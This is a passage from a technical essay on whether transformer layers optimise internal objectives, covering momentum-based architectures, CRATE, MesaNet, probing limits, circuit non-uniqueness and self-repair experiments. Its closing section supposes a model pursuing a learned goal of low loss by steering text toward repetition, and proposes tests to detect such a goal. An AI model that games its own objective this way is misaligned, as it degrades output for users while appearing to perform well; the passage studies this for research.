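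Zimin and colleagues write that they "do not view transformers as consistently minimizing or maximizing a fixed energy", since different layers may behave quite differently. They regard optimisation algorithms as "design analogies" rather than literal solvers. They cite *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Wipf and others, 2022), which constructs an energy whose gradient descent steps closely match a transformer's forward pass.

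Their own design replaces plain descent with an algorithm that Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983. Alongside each token representation $X$, the network carries a second vector $V$, the velocity. The attention part becomes

$$X_{\text{in}} = X + \mu V, \qquad V \leftarrow \beta V + \gamma\,\mathrm{Attn}(X_{\text{in}}), \qquad X \leftarrow X + V,$$

and the feed-forward part works the same way. Training chooses the numbers $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each step. An ordinary layer adds its output to the running vector once. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and leaving normalisation aside, the next part adds half of that output again, the one after it a quarter, and so on.

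The table gives each network's lowest validation loss on TinyStories and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The network in the middle row uses the older heavy-ball method, which has a velocity but does not look ahead to $X_{\text{in}}$.

| Update rule | TinyStories, 124M parameters | OpenWebText, 124M | OpenWebText, 354M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.106 | 2.990 | 2.758 |
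| Heavy ball | 1.083 | 2.925 | 2.705 |
| Nesterov | 1.078 | 2.920 | 2.702 |

On OpenWebText, Nesterov's method lowers perplexity by about 7% in the smaller network and 5% in the larger one. Nearly all the gain comes from the velocity, since looking ahead lowers the loss by at most 0.005.

In classical optimisation, velocity helps because successive gradients come from the same function, so old gradients remain informative. That explanation does not apply if each layer has its own energy. The direction of the steps also seems to matter little. One variant subtracts the layers' outputs instead of adding them, and its loss on TinyStories was 1.080, almost the same as with Nesterov's method. Training can compensate by reversing the signs of the weights, so the design does not determine whether the network climbs or descends its energies.

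### What the extra parameters explain

The parameter counts in the table leave out a second set of embeddings, which gives the velocity its starting value. These embeddings add 38.6 million parameters to the smaller network and 51.5 million to the larger one, increases of about 31% and 15%. They require almost no extra computation, because the network only looks them up.

Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, tested whether extra parameters alone could explain the gain. Their best design, TMMFormer, adds a learned factor that controls how much of the velocity enters the token representation. Its loss on OpenWebText was 2.934, compared with 2.941 for their YuriiFormer and 3.008 for an ordinary transformer. Widening an ordinary transformer to about as many parameters as TMMFormer lowered its loss on TinyStories from 1.158 to 1.145, closing about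 40% of the gap to TMMFormer's 1.127. The remaining difference is much larger than the variation between training runs.

Gai and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of similar size with 18 layers instead of 12. It reached about 1.130, which would close roughly 90% of the gap, but interruptions disrupted the run and they draw no conclusion from it. The extra layers require more computation, whereas TMMFormer takes about as long to train as the ordinary 12-layer network.

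The widened network matches TMMFormer's size but has no second vector with its own embeddings. A cleaner test would remove only the extra embeddings, then only the velocity. Gai and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

They combined momentum with Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling and with Muon's preconditioning, which makes an update equally strong in all directions. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText.

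| | No preconditioning | Adam-style | Muon-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 3.008 | 3.015 | 3.033 |
| With momentum | 2.945 | 2.991 | 3.010 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from momentum, but their comparison does not fully isolate it. In the set-up they describe, all three networks with momentum initialise it from extra embeddings, which the networks without momentum lack.

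Preconditioning failed. If the layers' outputs were gradients of a badly scaled energy, rescaling them should have helped, as it often does in training. Gai and colleagues reply that normalisation already keeps the scales similar, and they prove that Adam-style rescaling has little effect in that case.

They also offer a theory of why momentum helps, in which every layer steps toward the same target. If the curvature is 100 times greater in the steepest direction than in the shallowest, the best plain step leaves 98% of the error in the worst direction after each layer, while momentum eventually leaves about 82%. But in this theory the ordinary network repeats one step of fixed size, whereas each layer of a real transformer has its own matrices and could move a different distance in each direction.

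Some of the benefit may come from the weights being easier to train. When Gai and colleagues trained both networks with AdamW alone, instead of Muon and AdamW together, TMMFormer's advantage on OpenWebText shrank from 0.074 to 0.041. The momentum networks also finished training in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

### A network derived from compression

Zimin and colleagues do not specify one energy for the whole trained network, so there is no single number to follow through the layers. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start from an explicit objective. Their network, CRATE, treats patches of an image as tokens and aims to maximise

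$$R(Z) - R^c(Z;U) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 .$$

Here $Z$ contains all the token vectors. The coding rate $R(Z)$ estimates the storage needed to record them to a given precision, and is higher when they are more spread out. $R^c$ is the sum of their coding rates after projection onto each of several groups of directions, $U$. The last term counts the non-zero entries in $Z$. A high score therefore means the tokens are spread out overall, compact within each group, and described by few non-zero numbers. Attention is meant to lower $R^c$, and a step that replaces the feed-forward layer is meant to make the vectors sparse while keeping their overall spread.

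Yu and colleagues measured compression and sparsity at every layer of a trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that the vectors became sparser with depth, except at the last layer, where the number of non-zero entries rose. Models with more layers also tended to optimise the objectives better.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found an error in the derivation of the attention step. The coding rate is a sum of logarithms of eigenvalues, and near 1 each logarithm is approximately

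$$\log\lambda \approx (\lambda - 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - 1)^2 .$$

The derivation takes the gradient of only the second term. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the logarithm has a slope of 0.67, so a descent step of size 0.1 lowers $\lambda$ to 1.43. The second term alone has a slope of −0.5, so the same step raises $\lambda$ to 1.55. In a 12-layer network with random weights and only these attention steps, every layer increased the quantity it was supposed to reduce.

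The complete network behaves differently because its other steps also affect the objective. Hu and colleagues rewrote the objective as a quantity to minimise, $\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 + R^c - R$, and measured it across the layers of CRATE and three variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small-image datasets. Before training, it fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. As training progressed, its value rose at nearly every layer in all the networks. Training therefore improved classification but worsened the objective that had inspired the networks' design. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks compress too much and discard useful information.

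The variants show how much the derivation contributes to accuracy on CIFAR-10:

- The version that follows the flawed derivation exactly reached 76.9%.
- Reversing the sign of its attention step, so that the step lowers the coding rate as intended, raised accuracy to 81.5%.
- Keeping the original sign but transposing the output matrix raised it to 85.5%, although the derivation gives no reason for this change.
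- CRATE as Yu and colleagues used it, with a freely learned output matrix, reached 86.7%.

Correcting the derivation helped, but departing from it helped more.

The objective does predict some differences between networks. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks with different settings and compared the objective's value in each with the generalisation gap, the difference between validation and training loss. Among the narrower networks, the rank correlation was 0.445, the highest of the 23 measures tested, so the network with the better value also had the smaller gap in about 72% of pairs. Adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on each dataset.

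The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), presents transformers in general as optimisation algorithms that compress data step by step, and derives a causal version of CRATE for text. But Hu and colleagues note that their measure is not properly defined for a standard transformer, because it learns separate matrices for queries, keys and values, while CRATE uses one matrix for all three. CRATE's results therefore cannot show that a standard transformer optimises this objective.

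### Solving a regression at every token

In the mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2023, the optimisation is not a matter of interpretation, because the layer contains an explicit solver. At token $t$, each head finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\le t}\lVert v_i - \Phi k_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

and outputs $\Phi q_t$. It treats the keys as inputs and the values as answers, fits a linear rule to all the pairs so far, and applies the rule to the query. With keys 1 and 2, values 3 and 6, and a query of 4, linear attention computes $(3\cdot1 + 6\cdot2)\cdot4 = 60$. The mesa-layer also divides by the sum of the squared keys, which is 5, and gets 12 if the penalty is negligible.

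Von Oswald and colleagues found that a network with one softmax attention layer and one mesa-layer, which solves a least-squares problem, predicted their artificial sequences better than transformers with seven attention layers did. This is weak evidence about ordinary text, because a least-squares solver suits the artificial sequences whether or not transformers contain one.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, tested the idea on real text. The original layer could not learn to give older tokens less weight, which made its perplexity about 23% worse at 400 million parameters. They added this ability and a solver that approaches the exact answer in up to 30 steps, then trained models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. MesaNet and the transformer they compared it with had the same overall design, number of parameters and training data, and they tuned the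 learning rate separately for each.

MesaNet and the transformer had about the same average perplexity, but MesaNet predicted better early in a text and the transformer better later on. The table gives accuracy on three groups of tests, and includes another transformer whose attention layers could each attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, half the full length.

| Test | MesaNet | Transformer | Transformer with shorter reach |
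|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs longer context | 45.0% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| Recalling information from the prompt | 41.8% | 52.3% | 40.8% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

The transformer probably has better recall because it keeps the key and value of every earlier token, while each mesa-layer head summarises them in two matrices of fixed size. Limiting the transformer's memory reduced its recall to about MesaNet's level. The mesa-layer already solves this regression almost exactly, so the full transformer's advantage suggests that softmax attention does more than approximate it.

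Gated linear attention is a baseline for measuring what MesaNet's solver adds, because the mesa-layer computes the same thing when the solver takes no steps. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 11.77 with gated linear attention and 11.49 with the mesa-layer, a difference of about 0.02 in loss. Recall rose from 39.6% to 41.8%. Extra state is an unlikely explanation, because the solver's additional matrix increases total memory use by less than 1%. Extra computation is harder to rule out, because a mesa-layer with 30 solver steps needs roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as a gated linear attention layer.

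Von Oswald and colleagues also ran the trained MesaNet with fewer solver steps. Its loss rose, especially late in a text, so the network relies on accurate solutions. But its other weights had adapted to 30 steps, so its predictions were likely to worsen somewhat anyway. When each head could stop once its answer was accurate enough, an average of about nine steps gave the same loss as 30. In each layer, only one or two heads had problems that became harder to solve as the text grew longer.

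MesaNet's designers chose squared error and wrote the solver, but training determines which keys and values each head uses. Von Oswald and colleagues relate MesaNet to mesa-optimisation because the network learns its objectives, though not its optimiser. MesaNet is therefore a clear example of in-context fitting, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce such a solver.

DeltaNet, a related layer, takes one gradient step at each token on the squared error for the latest key and value. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry of the key its own step size, which the layer adjusts as it processes text. This enlarges the layer's memory by at most 0.05%. At 340 million parameters, recall improved by 32% over DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters, a measure of the regression error left on repeated prompts fell by 39%, but perplexity and general test scores stayed level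 with DeltaNet's, so regression error was probably not what limited next-token prediction at that scale.

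## How to tell an internal objective from a description that fits

If a quantity falls from layer to layer, that is weak evidence that the network optimises it, because many other quantities fall along the same path. Suppose a token representation has two entries, and the output head gives token A a score equal to the first entry and token B a score of zero. In texts where A comes next, three layers move the vector from (0, 4) to (3, 0), the centre of a cluster of such vectors.

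| Vector | Next-token loss | Squared distance to the cluster centre |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0.69 | 25 |
| (1, 2) | 0.31 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 0.13 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0.05 | 0 |

Both the loss and the distance to (3, 0) fall at every step, so this path fits a network that minimises either one. From (6, 0), a network that minimises the loss would leave the vector alone or move it further to the right, while one that minimises the distance would move it back to (3, 0), raising the loss from 0.002 to 0.05.

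The distance was easy to find because it only measures how far the vector is from where it ended up, and almost any process that converges lowers that distance. Even if a path wanders, some function falls along it as long as the path never returns to the same point, because one can assign the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the points it visits and fill in the rest smoothly. An objective is informative only if it also predicts what happens to vectors that weren't used to choose it.

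### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, has the same problem. Researchers observe a policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) and look for a reward function that the policy maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. One is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

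If the agent always acts optimally, watching it in more environments can narrow the set of reward functions that fit its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this fails when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. The paper describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

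A person who always orders tea when offered tea or coffee may prefer tea and choose what they like best. They may instead prefer coffee and choose what they like least, or have no preference and order tea out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same orders.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help an observer identify a person's true goals from behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. This length depends on the programming language, so the argument assumes a reasonable one. The "habit" description is among the simplest because it adds almost no length to the policy itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no length, so a person's true goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the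 planner or the reward that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

Part of this result applies to activations. The changes that layers make to a vector correspond to the policy, and the rule that turns an objective into those changes corresponds to the planner. If researchers can choose any rule, any objective fits, as with an unrestricted preconditioner. The objective's sign is also ambiguous, since climbing an energy and descending its negative produce the same steps.

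The pessimistic conclusion applies less well to neural networks, because the theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Two networks can produce identical outputs even if one stores an answer for every situation and the other computes a score for each option and picks the highest. A researcher can look for these scores inside the network and change them. This helps only if the network keeps its objective separate from the procedure that uses it. The gradient-descent construction for regression does not keep the two separate.

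### What a probe can establish

Probes, which read a property from a network's internal vectors, are especially uninformative about objectives. The interaction energy and the distance to a cluster centre are functions of the token representations, so a flexible enough probe could always recover them, even if no layer uses them. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes more generally that an expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline.

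*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a baseline in which each word gets a random tag that the probe has to memorise. A probe with hidden layers identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but also reached 92.8% on the random tags. Its high score on parts of speech could therefore come largely from the probe's own ability to memorise words.

The random-tag baseline is also imperfect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when they read a network with random weights. Accuracy on random tags must therefore depend partly on the representation, perhaps on how clearly it identifies each word.

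Even a probe that passes such a control shows only that information is present. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes accurately recovered properties that the network did not need for its task. If the network remains accurate after researchers suppress a property, it did not need that property, but a drop in accuracy does not prove that it did. A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because the network may store it in a form that the probe cannot read.

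### Several explanations of one computation

Interventions are better evidence than probes because they test what the network uses, but they can still support several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

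They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so this intervention test could not determine which algorithm the network used.

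Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear whether they would have more or fewer competing interpretations.

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Most studies avoid this by using linear maps, but their conclusions then depend on the assumption that the network stores information linearly.

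Language models also have redundant circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which "A B C D" appears in the input and the model later has to continue "A B C" with "D". Circuits found with rare tokens differed from those found with common ones, but they worked on each other's inputs. In every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the same tests did detect a difference there.

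*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. To answer "Scar" to one question, the model first had to work out that the question was about Simba. Copying in the neurons' values from a question whose answer was "Simba" changed the answer to "Simba". The full group of neurons caused such a change in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause it.

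If several groups of neurons carry out the same computation, researchers can still ask what it optimises. The XOR result is more troubling because different algorithms fit the same network. Likewise, descent on the loss and movement toward clusters might both fit the same set of layers.

### Choosing the objective before measuring

Experimenters can avoid fitting an objective to the data used to test it by writing down its formula, the layers it covers and at least one rival before measuring anything. To test clustering, they could compute the cluster centres from one set of texts and track the vectors from another. They would have to exclude the distance to a vector's own final position, because nobody knows that position until the run is over.

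Researchers could then compare how well each candidate predicts the direction in which the next layer moves the vector, giving every candidate the same freedom to fit step sizes and preconditioners. One rival should be very simple, such as the rule that a layer adds the same average vector regardless of the text. An objective gains support if it predicts the movement clearly better than its rivals on new kinds of text. A tie leaves the question open, and losing to the average vector would count heavily against the objective.

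*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers should report which explanations they considered. If they test only descent on the loss and descent toward clusters, one will fit better even if the network does neither.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with randomised weights. Some activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for testing many activations at once would remove the correlations. A harder problem is an effect that is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

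To check whether a description would fit even an untrained network, researchers can run their whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 of 20 such copies, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Researchers could also shuffle the next-token labels among the prompts and recalculate Wu and Varshney's k-means scores.

Shuffling tests whether the groups are related to the next token. Random weights test whether training produced the groups, since prompts with the same continuation often share words and might group together in any network. Clustering by next token would need to exceed both baselines to count as learned. If random networks clustered as strongly, the architecture could still be optimising something, but training could not explain the clustering, just as it cannot explain the general merging of tokens in *Part 1*,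 which was stronger with random weights.

### Disturbing a representation

An optimiser should recover from disruptions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Later layers compensated, and when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, they restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost. The model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, so it had not been prepared for this kind of recovery.

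Some of this self-repair can be explained without an objective. In a second group of layers, the feed-forward parts normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the attention layer was removed. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score and a later part subtracts 70% of whatever the head added. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although the later part followed the same fixed rule throughout.

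Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the final normalisation also produces some of the repair. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If it also shortens the final vector by 2%, normalisation scales the remaining scores up by 2%, to 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has changed its output. By their rough estimate, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's contribution on average.

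Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text and found that it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model predicted better without the head. They tentatively suggest that each layer may treat its input as a guess and reduce the remaining error. This would fit the finding that some heads contribute less when an experimenter adds their output to their input. However, heads that look for repeated patterns or attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against the suggestion.

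Other experiments disturb the running vector itself. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector at one layer and found that the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed representations returned toward 1 over later layers. But the cosine can rise without any correction. If the original vector is (10, 0) and the disturbed one is (10, 5), their cosine is 0.89. Adding (30, 0) to both raises it to 0.99, although they still differ by (0, 5). The paper also found that the disturbance shrank exponentially along the injected direction. This is better evidence of correction, although part of the disturbance may have turned into other directions.

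*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in two of the models it examines, neighbouring layers in the first two thirds of the network tend to add opposing vectors. Each layer might be correcting the one before. Gradient descent with too large a step would produce a similar pattern by overshooting and coming back, as would a fixed rule that removes part of the latest addition. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change one layer's output by various amounts and measure how the next layer responds.

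What the layers correct also matters. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activation vector at an early layer of six language models by various angles and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to directions that carry meaning, such as the average difference between sentences with "he" and "she", than to mixtures of two such directions. For two directions with equal effects, an even mixture must be about 5% larger than either alone to have the same effect. Random directions showed no such difference.

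We would expect this small difference from a filter that removes noise and preserves meaning. If an experimenter changes "he" to "she" inside the network, a good filter passes the change on. An optimiser with a fixed target would reverse the change, but one that takes its target from the text might not, so the result does not rule out optimisation.

Recovery from a damaged prompt is easier to explain. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained attention-only transformers on clean number sequences and found that they could often continue a sequence correctly even with some of its numbers replaced. The intact numbers can still show the pattern, as they do when one number is missing from 2, 4, 6, 8. In the first layer of their larger model, restoring the vector at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring one elsewhere. By the fourth or fifth layer,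 restoring the vector at a damaged position had almost no effect. The network seems to work from the intact numbers instead of repairing the damaged ones.

A convincing test would disturb information that later layers cannot reread from the prompt, while keeping the normalisation factor fixed. Evidence for an internal objective would be stronger if the network returned to the same answer after disturbances of many sizes and directions, with later layers adjusting what they add to suit each disturbance. If every layer only cancels a fixed fraction of what it receives, an objective is not needed to explain the recovery.

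### Changing the supposed objective

If a network represents an objective, changing that representation should change all the behaviour that depends on it. Suppose a chess network appears to assign a queen a higher value than a rook. If an experimenter lowers the queen's internal value, the network should start trading queens for rooks and defend its queen less, including in many positions that weren't used to find the representation. If its moves change only in the positions that were used, or it plays worse in general, the experimenter has probably altered a particular response or damaged something the network needs.

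Yavuz's experiments show how easily damage can look like a meaningful change. In a separate study of questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons held nearly the same values for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

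The switch from "Scar" to "Simba" is more specific, because the new answer came from the question that supplied the values. But values from unrelated questions often weakened the original answer too, so an experimenter should predict the new behaviour, not just the loss of the old one.

*Position* (2026) points out that such experiments also assume the change does not activate a dormant pathway. An altered value could redirect the network through a route it does not normally use. Testing several ways of making the same change would reduce this risk.

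### An experiment in which clustering and prediction conflict

Clustering and prediction usually favour the same representations, so an experimenter has to construct cases where they favour different ones. The following experiment would do so in a six-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, the size of Wu and Varshney's smallest network.

Each prompt consists of 20 plus or minus signs in random order and then a question mark. The next token is either "a" or "b". If $n$ is the number of plus signs, the probability of "a" is

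$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(n-10)/2}} .$$

The training prompts contain only 6, 10 or 14 plus signs, equally often, so the correct probabilities are 12%, 50% and 88%. Each count allows at least 38,760 orders, which leaves plenty for testing. The network trains only on the next-token loss at the answer, until its probabilities on new orders are within one percentage point of the correct ones. Its vectors at the question mark should then form three groups.

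The test prompts contain 11 or 13 plus signs, counts that were absent from the training data. The log-odds of "a" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "b") rise linearly with the number of plus signs, so a network that learned the simplest rule would predict the new cases correctly. A network that pulled vectors into groups would move the vector for 11 toward the one for 10, and the vector for 13 toward the one for 14.

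| Plus signs | Correct probability of "a" | Probability if the vector joins the nearest group | Resulting increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 62% | 50% | 0.030 |
| 13 | 82% | 88% | 0.017 |

The increases are small, but the experimenter knows the correct probabilities exactly and can calculate the expected loss without sampling any answers. The two cases also rule out overconfidence alone as an explanation, because it would move both predictions away from 50%, whereas clustering moves the first toward 50% and the second away from it.

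The experimenter would train ten networks from different random weights and run each on 1,000 prompts of both new kinds. After the third and sixth layers, they would measure how far each vector is from the nearest group's average, as a fraction of the distance between neighbouring groups. They would also estimate the loss at the third layer with a linear map fitted to the training counts. If the networks cluster vectors even when this worsens prediction, the relative distance should be smaller and the loss higher at layer six than at layer three, for both counts and in most of the networks. If the loss does not rise and the final predictions stay near 62% and 82%, that would be evidence against a separate clustering objective.

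A negative result means little unless the test can detect clustering. To check this, the experimenter should train ten more networks with an explicit penalty for vectors that lie far from their group's average. If these networks do not pull the new vectors toward the groups either, the test is too weak. Networks with random weights would show how much the architecture alone changes the distances.

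A positive result could also mean that the network learned to choose the nearest of three stored answers, a rule that works perfectly on the training prompts. To check this, the experimenter could continue training with some prompts that contain 11 or 13 plus signs. If the pull soon disappears, it probably came from a gap in the training data. If it persists, and a network trained on all the counts from the start predicts them correctly, a bias toward clusters becomes more likely. To show that the network represents clustering as an objective, the experimenter would still have to change that representation.

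### From a falling quantity to a goal

A quantity that falls during a forward pass describes how the network's vectors change. To count as a goal, it would also have to influence the network's outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. The squared error in the regression networks influences the prediction, but nothing in those networks compares the consequences of different answers. The error's minimum also changes with every prompt, whereas a goal should favour recognisably the same outcome across situations, even if the means of reaching it differ.

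The next-token loss illustrates the difference. It falls from layer to layer in many language models, and training selects for low loss. A model whose goal was low loss would also try to make the text easier to predict. When writing a story, it might repeat one word for a page, since every later token would then be nearly certain. Ordinary training on text doesn't reward this, because the model's predictions cannot change the text.

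Repetition alone would not prove that a model has a goal of making later text predictable, since a repeated word is often the most likely continuation of a text that already repeats it. An experimenter would need to give the model a choice between a likely next word that leads to unpredictable text and a less likely one that leads to predictable text. A model that only predicts the next word would favour the likely one. A model would be acting on the goal if it consistently chose the less likely word across many kinds of text, and stopped doing so when the experimenter altered its internal estimate of how predictable the text would be.
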